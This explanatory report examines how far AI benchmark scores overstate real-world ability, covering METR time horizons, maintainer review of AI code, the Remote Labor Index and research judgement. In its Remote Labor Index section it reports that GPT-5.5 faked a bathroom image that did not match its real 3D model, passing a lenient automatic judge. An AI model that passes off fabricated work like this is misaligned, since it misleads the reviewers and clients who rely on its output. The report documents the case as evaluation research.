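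If the gap is constant, computer-use horizons should grow as fast as the others, which researchers can test. In March 2025 computer-use horizons were about 50 times shorter, at roughly two minutes compared with 100. If they kept doubling every four to seven months, they would reach 15 to 75 minutes by the end of 2026. In Epoch AI's small trial in early 2026, agents failed at a two-hour job of moving an article to two websites. This result fits a constant gap, but it would also fit slower growth in computer-use horizons. In January 2026 METR's author still gave the gap as 40 to 100 times, citing the 2025 comparison. He also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

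The gap between software tasks and self-driving looks more like a growing one. If the horizon on software tasks doubles every four months, against about 20 months for Tesla's software, the ratio between the two horizons doubles every five months and grows more than fivefold in a year. METR had to estimate the driving horizon differently, from how long the cars drive between failures. Driving was also the only domain in the comparison with data from real use instead of a benchmark, and it showed the slowest growth. But the data cover only one product, in a field where a rare mistake can kill someone, and they are weak evidence about office work or research.

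METR warns that it had very few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. The date of full automation depends on the skills AI learns last, and METR's comparison left out most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Readers of Witkin's essay cited this comparison as evidence that the trend holds beyond METR's tasks. In a discussion reproduced by Transformer, Witkin replied to one of them that the other benchmarks share many of the same flaws. That is a fair objection to counting nine similar trends as nine independent confirmations, but it doesn't explain why driving's growth rate was so different from the rest.

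### When longer jobs are not harder

SWE-Lancer raises a different problem, because a job's price did not predict whether o1 would succeed at it. The benchmark contains about 1,400 jobs from the freelance website Upwork, worth over a million dollars in total. METR had expected price to predict success, because the jobs need much the same skills as the tasks in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. The result comes from one model and one set of jobs, and the METR author still could not explain it in January 2026.

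Price may be a poor guide to hours, since clients may also pay for urgency or rare skills. In that case, SWE-Lancer provides no evidence about task length. But if expensive jobs do take longer, the result means that length barely affects difficulty for this kind of work, and the horizon stops being a useful measure. In the formula for the difficulty gap, k = 2^(c/b), b would be close to zero and k would be very large. For example, a penalty of c = 1.8 gives k = 8 when b = 0.6, but k = 147 when b = 0.25. METR considers a horizon meaningless when most models on a benchmark have a b below 0.25. For SWE-Lancer, it recommends tracking the share of the total pay that a model could earn.

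### Real records and difficult teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that models ranked almost the same on 94 tasks built from real records as on 146 tasks built from benchmarks (r = 0.99). This doesn't show whether the gap between real work and benchmarks is fixed or growing, because a gap that grew equally for every model would leave the ranking unchanged, just as a fixed gap would.

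The benchmark-built tasks were harder by 10.4 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.4), which counts against the idea that real material is harder in itself. But the researchers had turned the real records into short exercises that a program can check, which removed much of their messiness.

The same benchmark offers better evidence on whether a messy feature lowers the scores of strong models less. Each model does a task alone, then in a team where everything goes well, and then with a teammate who causes a problem, for example by withholding a key fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The results count only tasks the model can solve alone. The problem teammate lowered scores by 20 to 47 points, and the strongest models lost the fewest.

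Measuring the penalty in odds gives a different result. The formula for k uses this scale, on which a constant penalty divides every model's odds of success by the same number.

| Model | Score in a smooth team | Score with a problem teammate | Points lost | Odds of success divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 76.5% | 21 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 76.6% | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.1% | 39.4% | 47 | 10 |
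| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6% | 19.1% | 46 | 8 |

Across all 18 models, the problem teammate divided the odds by roughly 5 to 16, and by at least as much for the strongest models as for the weakest. Strong models lose fewer percentage points mainly because they start close to 100%. A fixed penalty would produce this pattern. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different tasks. It also compares models available at about the same time instead of following progress over several years.

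The averages also hide a skill on which the gap grows as models become more capable. In the conflict tasks, a teammate pushes for a poor division of resources and threatens to walk away. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best division every time when they worked alone with all the facts, but in only 14% of runs with this teammate. Models that did better on the other teamwork skills tended to do worse here, and giving models more time to reason made them give in more often.

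## Automatic graders compared with human reviewers

Researchers can have an automatic grader and a human reviewer judge the same AI answer to the same task. If the grader accepts work that the person who asked for it would send back, part of the difficulty gap comes from scoring. Researchers can measure how large that part is through holistic review, in which someone who would have to use the work judges all of it.

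### Changes that passed the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026, METR's Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush published a comparison of automatic grading and human review on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder summarized it in *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the hidden tests, and in the main analysis the researchers assumed that maintainers would reject any that had not.

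The maintainers decided whether to merge each change or ask for more work, without knowing whether a model or a person had written it. The changes included 47 human-written ones that the projects had previously merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers evidently differ in taste, so a refusal doesn't always mean the work is bad.

To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, which means that they accept the model's changes half as often as the human ones. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

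Adjusted scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment probably overstates the models' performance, because it assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If reviewers accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the changes are good, rather than the 50% that the adjustment gives. The 68% is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, since it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

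Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal, often poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of these basic failures among its passing changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

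These reasons have different implications for forecasts. Better instructions might quickly correct bad style, but if a change passes the automatic grader without fixing the problem, the benchmark has counted an unsolved task as solved.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. The researchers thought better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. But they also made review easier to pass by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests and by deleting leftover debugging files. Maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, which made the review less realistic.

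### A firm level and a weak trend

Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. The table shows how this result and the average difference change when METR uses only part of the data (standard errors in brackets).

| Data counted | Test score minus maintainers' score, in points | Extra yearly rise in test scores, in points |
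|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The difference in level is at least about four standard errors in every row. The trend is much less stable, and it reverses for scikit-learn. Counting only leading models removes GPT-5, which had pulled down the end of the maintainers' trend line because it was one of the two newest models and wrote poor code by their standards.

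The researchers also fitted a separate time horizon to each kind of score. The ratio of the two horizons is a direct estimate of k for the switch from grading by tests to grading by maintainers.

| Model, by release date | 50% horizon, tests | 50% horizon, maintainers | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
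| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

These horizons are rough because most SWE-bench Verified problems are short and their completion times are only estimates. METR trusts the conclusion that tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not any conclusion about whether k is growing. Its 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

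METR put the overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about sevenfold. If that factor is constant, the delay is 11 months with a doubling time of four months, or 20 months with a doubling time of seven. Becker, one of the researchers, similarly argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so gaps of two- to tenfold close quickly, according to The Decoder. The delay formula gives 3 to 20 months for his ranges. This estimate holds only if the overstatement factor stays constant, which his own study could not establish.

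Forecasters should also be careful about multiplying this factor by the factor of 5 to 18 for missing background knowledge, because doing so could count some of the same difficulty twice. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code, maintainers graded the solutions by hand, and the models still did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. There was no visible extra penalty for human grading, though with so few issues a penalty could easily have been missed.

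### METR's earlier comparison on larger tasks

METR ran a smaller version of the 2026 study in August 2025. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from METR's trial of developer productivity. The issues came from two large open-source projects and had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. They were much bigger than typical SWE-bench problems. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

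The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. This is close to the 44% predicted from its benchmark results, using the formula in the first section with a one-hour horizon, b = 0.6 and a task length of 1.3 hours. Under automatic scoring, these real tasks were about as hard for the model as METR's benchmark tasks.

But when METR staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, one per task, they judged that none was ready to merge. Every change had at least three of the five kinds of fault they looked for.

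| Fault | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The model's version worked just like the human one, but it included needless checks, did not use the project's existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

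A change that fails review can still be useful. The changes that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original maintainers spent on the tasks. These estimates leave out the time a person spends reading the AI's code, and they are very rough because the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

Four passing changes are also too few to show how large the gap is. If maintainers would merge half of such changes, all four would still fail one time in 16. The 2025 reviewers were also stricter, because they counted missing tests as a fault. Readers commenting on *METR Research Update* added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. One reader suggested that the extra work needed to satisfy a reviewer grows in proportion to a task's difficulty. In that case repairs would remain about a third of the job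 on longer tasks.

### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic graders can also be too harsh. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, described in the first section, found faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems, including tests that reject correct solutions. METR saw much less of this. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. The two results are hard to compare because OpenAI looked only at problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently, where faulty tests are more likely, and METR did not choose its 31 changes at random.

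OpenAI's higher figure would not eliminate the difference METR found. If models failed all 82 faulty problems and maintainers would have accepted half of the failed solutions, the models' acceptance rate would rise by about 8 points, or 12 after dividing by 68%. The average difference would then fall from 24 points to about 12.

OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but then found similar problems in it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks under a researcher's supervision and confirmed 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

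Some tests required details that the instructions did not include, such as one particular way of writing the solution. Others were too lax and accepted incomplete work. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests are slightly too rare to explain all of these passes. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or remembered the original solutions from training.

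Stricter tests can also give wrong results. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) uses 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites, that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A stricter set of tests rejected 60 of them. The researchers checked these results and judged that eight of the 60 had been wrongly rejected, mostly because the stricter tests required details such as the name of a helper function. They also found faults in three of the 30 changes that had passed both sets of tests.

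Human approval also has weaknesses. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes in which AI agents tried to make software faster, found no association between including a test and getting the change merged. In most of the merged changes that had tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show an improvement. A merge shows that a maintainer was willing to accept the change, which is what a forecast of AI's usefulness needs, but it is weaker evidence that the change works.

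Evaluators can turn some reviewers' demands into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this with comments from past code reviews. In one case, a reviewer objected that a working change would break other people's programs and asked for an optional setting instead. The benchmark tests separately whether a model's change works and whether it respects such limits, and many of the working changes failed the second test. Evaluators can therefore measure this part of the scoring gap without a new human review each time, although the tests still depend on objections that human reviewers once raised.

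### Reviews of newer models

The newest model in METR's 2026 study came out in September 2025, and coding models have improved a lot since then. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI coding company Cognition published in June 2026, covers more recent models. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 repositories wrote FrontierCode's criteria for an acceptable change and spent over 40 hours on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest subset, at 13.4%. Cognition's hardest tasks are presumably much harder than a typical SWE-bench problem, so this score doesn't show that the gap has grown since METR's study. Measuring the gap would require scoring the same answers with ordinary tests as well.

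In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks outside coding, taken from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

However, AI can fall short of a fixed standard and still improve quickly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. They found that AI was improving continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This is evidence against the idea that progress appears only under automatic grading. But the tasks were limited to those a language model could plausibly do from text alone, so the result is weak evidence about large projects.

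Acceptance also varies with the type of work. *An Empirical Study of Failed Agentic Pull Requests in GitHub* (2026) covers 33,000 changes that coding agents proposed to software projects. Maintainers merged changes to documentation and build systems most often, and merged bug fixes and attempts to speed up software less often. Using a single factor to convert test pass rates into acceptance rates would hide this variation.

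### Client acceptance in the Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses human reviewers to grade AI work on whole commissioned projects, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a 3D model of a ring. It describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The AI succeeds if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

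| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the benchmark launched | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's result, published in July 2026, amounts to about 38 accepted projects out of 240, with a sampling error of roughly five percentage points either way. Better tools and a larger budget explain some of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models could operate professional software on a full desktop, and a second AI criticized their drafts before they submitted them. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project, compared with $30 for the models tested at launch.

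Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them, but high agreement is weak evidence of reliability when nearly all projects fail, because reviewers mostly give the same verdict. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The automation rate also has no adjustment like METR's for good human work that reviewers reject. If reviewers would accept only 68% of equally good work by a second professional, adjusting for this would raise Fable 5's rate from 15.8% to 23%.

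The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI could replace the human judges. It built an automatic judge that opens both versions of a project, and tuned it until its results for four older models matched the human ones. On newer models the judge was far too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the picture did not match its actual 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at using such software. The automatic judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could still help researchers follow relative progress, although tuning that works for one generation of models may fail for the next.

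Nobody can convert these scores into a k, because the Remote Labor Index projects have no meaningful time horizon. Success does not fall as projects get longer, and if anything it rises slightly. The Center for AI Safety cites music transcription as a job that is quick for a professional but still too hard for AI, while models finish in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours.

Odds offer a rough way to compare growth instead. Over about eight months, the best model's odds of success rose about sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index, which uses human reviewers, and about 13-fold on SWE-bench Pro, which is graded automatically. On a logarithmic scale, progress on the Remote Labor Index was about three quarters as fast as on SWE-bench Pro. This is only weak evidence of a growing gap, because the two benchmarks cover different work, one has many broken tasks, and the other changed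 its equipment between tests. The Remote Labor Index result does show that low scores under human review can rise quickly.

Even a high automation rate on the Remote Labor Index would leave some of the difficulty gap unmeasured, because the index excludes projects that require talking with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and self-contained.

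## Tasks with quick checks and tasks that need judgement

A reviewer can decide fairly quickly whether a finished floor plan or code change is good enough. Research decisions are harder to judge. A team that chooses one research direction over another may wait months to learn whether it chose well, and may never learn what the other direction would have produced. Forecasts of research automation therefore depend on whether models that improve at tasks that are quick to check also improve at research decisions.

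### Why training favours tasks that a program can score

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a program can score each attempt in seconds. If a score takes six months to arrive, the company may have replaced the model by then.

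Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this training raised scores in 2025 on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Between January and October, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10% to 25%. Most of these gains did not require larger training runs. The scores don't show whether other abilities improved, because tests with clear answers can't measure them.

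Developers can also use human raters or another model to score work that no program can grade, but these scores contain more errors, which slows learning. Suppose a new version of a model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the old version on 50%. A perfect grader would measure a difference of 10 points. A grader that misjudges 30% of successes and 30% of failures would pass 54% of the new version's work and 50% of the old version's, a difference of only 4 points. Detecting a difference 2.5 times smaller takes about six times as many scored attempts, and each costs more if a person scores it.

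More attempts help only if the errors are random. If raters consistently prefer confident writing, for example, training will teach the model to sound confident.

### Software projects that an AI can check for itself

Quick checks also help a model after training, while it is working. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). An AI can begin a large project by writing tests for the software it has to build. It then runs the tests, fixes what fails, and repeats as long as its budget allows. A bad decision usually does little lasting damage, because a later test exposes it. Several AIs can write separate sets of tests, so that one faulty set doesn't ruin the project. Agents on RE-Bench worked this way on a small scale when they kept running the scoring program. The feedback-loops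 gap in the AI 2027 forecast is the loss of such feedback.

An AI that catches its own mistakes could complete much longer projects. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 1% of a project's steps, and any mistake left unrepaired ruins the project. If it never notices its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing a project of 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If it catches and repairs 95% of them, only 0.05% of steps leave a mistake behind, and it has an even chance of completing a project of about 1,400 steps.

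| Share of mistakes the AI catches and repairs | Steps it completes half the time | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 1 |
| 50% | 140 | 2 |
| 75% | 280 | 4 |
| 95% | 1,400 | 20 |
| 99% | 6,900 | 100 |

Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now puts the factor at about 20, and thinks that well over 100 is plausible. In this illustration, the difference between 4 and 20 is the difference between catching 75% and 95% of mistakes. (The real comparison is less simple, because models can also check some of their work on METR's tasks.)

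The table also shows why Greenblatt expects superexponential growth on such tasks. Raising the share of mistakes an AI repairs from 50% to 75% doubles its horizon, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. An AI that repaired every mistake would have no limit on the length of its projects. Greenblatt thinks progress on these tasks is already superexponential, because an AI needs less general ability to notice a mistake when a test reveals it.

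Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that an AI can easily check for itself, tasks that only its developer can easily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. RE-Bench tasks belong to the first group, while SWE-bench Verified tasks belong to the second because their tests are hidden from the model. Greenblatt thinks that moving from the first group to the second hurts an AI's performance much more than moving from the second to the third. If he is right, training on automatic rewards explains only part of the gap, and an employer could close some of it without changing the model, by giving the AI a good way to measure its own progress.

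### What Greenblatt's agents built

Greenblatt tested this on two software projects that he estimated would take people 3 to 30 working years each. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or came close to a large commercial program in some respects, but lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code.

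People contributed some of the judgement. Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures to use and what infrastructure to build on, though he reused much of that guidance for other tasks. During the work he reminded the AI of its priorities, told it to continue when it stopped too early, and prompted it to clean up its code. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice per day would have considerably improved the results, because many mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

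He has not said what the two projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates of their size or of how much the AI achieved. He also chose the projects himself, and two are too few to establish a success rate. Even by his own estimates, the AI completed between 1% and a third of the work. That is compatible with a long horizon, because a person might also need months to get that far, but it is weaker evidence than a finished product.

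As further evidence, Greenblatt cites a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He also finds AIs especially good at building replacements for existing software. The original developers have already made the difficult decisions about features and behaviour, and the AI can compare its results with the original program's.

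These results suggest that benchmarks understate AI's ability at one kind of real work and overstate it at others. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The table applies Greenblatt's factors to this estimate. A k below 1 means the model does better on the real tasks than on the benchmark.

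| Kind of work | k | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Large, easily checked software projects that need few new ideas | 1/20 | 240 hours |
| METR's task suite | 1 | 12 hours |
| Randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 hours |

The 240 hours are about six working weeks, near the bottom of the range of a month to several years that Greenblatt gave for March 2026. The horizons for the two kinds of real work differ by a factor of 40 to 60, although both are mostly programming. A forecaster who used only one of these horizons would get a very different date depending on which one it was.

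Greenblatt thinks the factor of 2 or 3 for internal tasks is not growing rapidly. If it stays constant, the delay formula gives a delay of four to six months at a doubling time of four months. METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' reviews implies a much longer delay. METR's factor came from nearly 300 reviewed changes, whereas Greenblatt's is a personal estimate.

### When a horizon of years means little

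An AI can have a long horizon at 50% success and still fail often on much shorter tasks. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days.

METR's formula shows how unusual it would be for a model to have a long 50% horizon and a much shorter 90% horizon. A model with a slope b of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, has a 90% horizon of about 160 hours. For the 90% horizon to be 20 hours, b would have to be 0.33. A 50% horizon of ten years with a 90% horizon of eight hours would require a b of about 0.2, below the 0.25 at which METR considers a horizon meaningless.

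Within Greenblatt's predicted range, then, task length may be a very weak predictor of whether an AI will succeed. Success would depend mainly on other features of the task, such as whether the AI can build a good set of tests. He expects the 90% horizon to vary greatly with the task distribution. A company that knows which projects suit this method could assign them to AI and get years of work done, but the average horizon would not help it choose them.

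### Where good ideas matter

AI does not always do well on tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task in which they had to improve something that people had already optimized heavily. The result was easy to verify, but the AI made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments, was poor at finding and choosing between ideas, and wasted time waiting for runs to finish. On the software projects, where the AI mostly knew what to do next, it had done months of work.

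Poor judgement was also the main obstacle when Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects. The agents made questionable choices or considered something good when it wasn't. They still completed parts of straightforward projects that would take an unassisted person between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt often compensated by having them work more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra low-value work.

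An AI can make up for a lower success rate by making more attempts only if the extra attempts are cheap. Suppose an expert's ideas succeed one time in 5 and an AI's one time in 50, so the expert needs 5 attempts on average and the AI needs 50. Each attempt costs $2,000 in labour for the expert and $50 for the AI, plus the computing cost of the experiment.

| Computing cost per experiment | Expert's cost per success | AI's cost per success |
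|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,050 | $3,000 |
| $100 | $10,500 | $7,500 |
| $1,000 | $15,000 | $52,500 |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $502,500 |

With these invented numbers, the AI is the better choice only when an experiment costs less than about $170. Large training runs cost far more, and an AI company has a limited supply of computing power. Greenblatt argues that to make better use of expensive experiments than the best human researchers do, an AI would need research taste as good as theirs. In April 2026 he thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

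AI can speed up research before then. As Greenblatt understands it, much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal work, so engineers with mediocre taste would still help a lot if they were very fast. People would supply the ideas and some of the judgement, and AI might carry out months of work on its own. The speedup depends on how much of AI research consists of tasks that can be checked quickly.

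Greenblatt says few current research tasks fit that description completely. Writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification comes close, because the AI can check the fast version's results against those of a slower, correct one. Well-specified internal tools also qualify, as do experiments on prompts and scaffolds if the company has a cheap benchmark. Optimizing a full-scale training run does not, because only expensive experiments can show whether a change made training worse. He is unsure about building tasks for reinforcement learning, because it is hard to tell whether such a task is reasonable and unclear how much harm flawed tasks do.

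How easily a task can be checked does not explain every difference in agents' success rates. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. Agents did worst at writing this code even though programmers can measure its speed and output. Such tasks may be longer, involve more existing code or need scarce hardware for testing.

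### METR's tests of judgement

METR added judgement tasks to its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues conclude in the title of their update that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

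In one judgement task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. A good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters, resist cheating, and produce results that people can interpret. METR researchers, who are unusually well qualified to judge such designs because they do this work themselves, scored the models' evaluations and considered none of them useful.

METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff. The count of useful designs would then stay at zero while quality rose, and a forecaster who looked only at the count would miss the progress.

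Finding no useful designs is stronger evidence when researchers review more of them. If they reject all of 10 designs, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If they reject all of 100, the limit falls to 3%. Human performance also matters, as it did in METR's coding study. If METR's researchers would also reject most evaluations designed by qualified people, the models' failure is weaker evidence about the difficulty gap.

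The improvement also has more than one possible explanation. Designing an evaluation involves programming, writing clearly and deciding what to measure. A model could pass the bar by getting better at programming and writing without getting better at deciding what to measure. Researchers could test this by having a model develop an expert's idea and comparing the result with an evaluation based on the model's own idea.

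In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task is a purer test of judgement than evaluation design, because the model has nothing to build and no test to run, so programming skill is of little use. It is also further from AI research, and Greenblatt thinks taste currently doesn't transfer well between fields, so a model that judges philosophy badly could still be good at judging experiments, or the reverse.

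Such tasks are hard to score because, as Lee notes, people may disagree about whether a piece of real work is done well. A model graded on its agreement with human scores loses points whenever it disagrees with them, even when it is right. This problem would grow as models approached the level of the people judging them.

Expert time is another obstacle. To measure a model's time horizon, METR normally runs the model six times on each task, or about 1,000 times in all, and programs score most of the results. If an expert needed half an hour to judge each result, every new model would take 500 hours, or about three working months. Evaluators will probably use far fewer results, which leaves wider margins of error.

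Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join UC Berkeley as a professor, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand why.

### A lag that closes or a separate ability

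If judgement lags behind programming, models will reach today's human level on METR's judgement tasks some time after they reach it on verifiable ones. If judgement is a separate ability, progress on verifiable tasks is little help in predicting when that will happen. METR's rating for evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, which fits a lag better than an ability that has stopped improving. But two ratings are too few to tell whether judgement improves as fast as programming.

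Greenblatt thinks taste improves substantially more slowly. In his view, it comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. Where reinforcement learning is difficult, taste has to come mainly from pretraining, which he guesses is progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

A difference of that size would make the lag grow over time instead of staying the same length. Suppose overall progress doubles the horizon every four months, and judgement improves at a half or a third of that rate. Over three years, verifiable tasks would gain nine doublings and judgement tasks the equivalent of 3 to 4.5, so the factor k between them would grow 23- to 64-fold. Progress that takes two years on verifiable tasks would take four to six years on judgement tasks. Greenblatt also thought that pretraining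 might advance especially fast in 2026, which would narrow the difference in rates.

If most internal company tasks are engineering, his estimate for judgement is compatible with his view that the gap on those tasks is not growing rapidly, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose 80% of the tasks are engineering and 20% need research judgement, and an AI's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on the engineering tasks but stays at 10% on the research tasks. Its success rate on a random sample of all the tasks would rise from 42% to 74%. Someone who saw only the overall figure could conclude that AI was rapidly learning to do research, although its judgement had not improved.

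The same problem affects measurements of whole companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a speed-up of about twofold within a year. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this speed-up holds at least on tasks that are easy to measure. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

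Developers can also turn some judgement tasks into verifiable ones. They could record which experiments researchers proposed and which succeeded, then train a model to predict the results. This would work best for small experiments that finish quickly. A company would have few examples of choices between large research programmes, each would take months or years to produce results, and the methods under study might be out of date by then. A model trained on small experiments might learn to choose well between large programmes, but Greenblatt's doubts about transfer between fields are a reason for caution.

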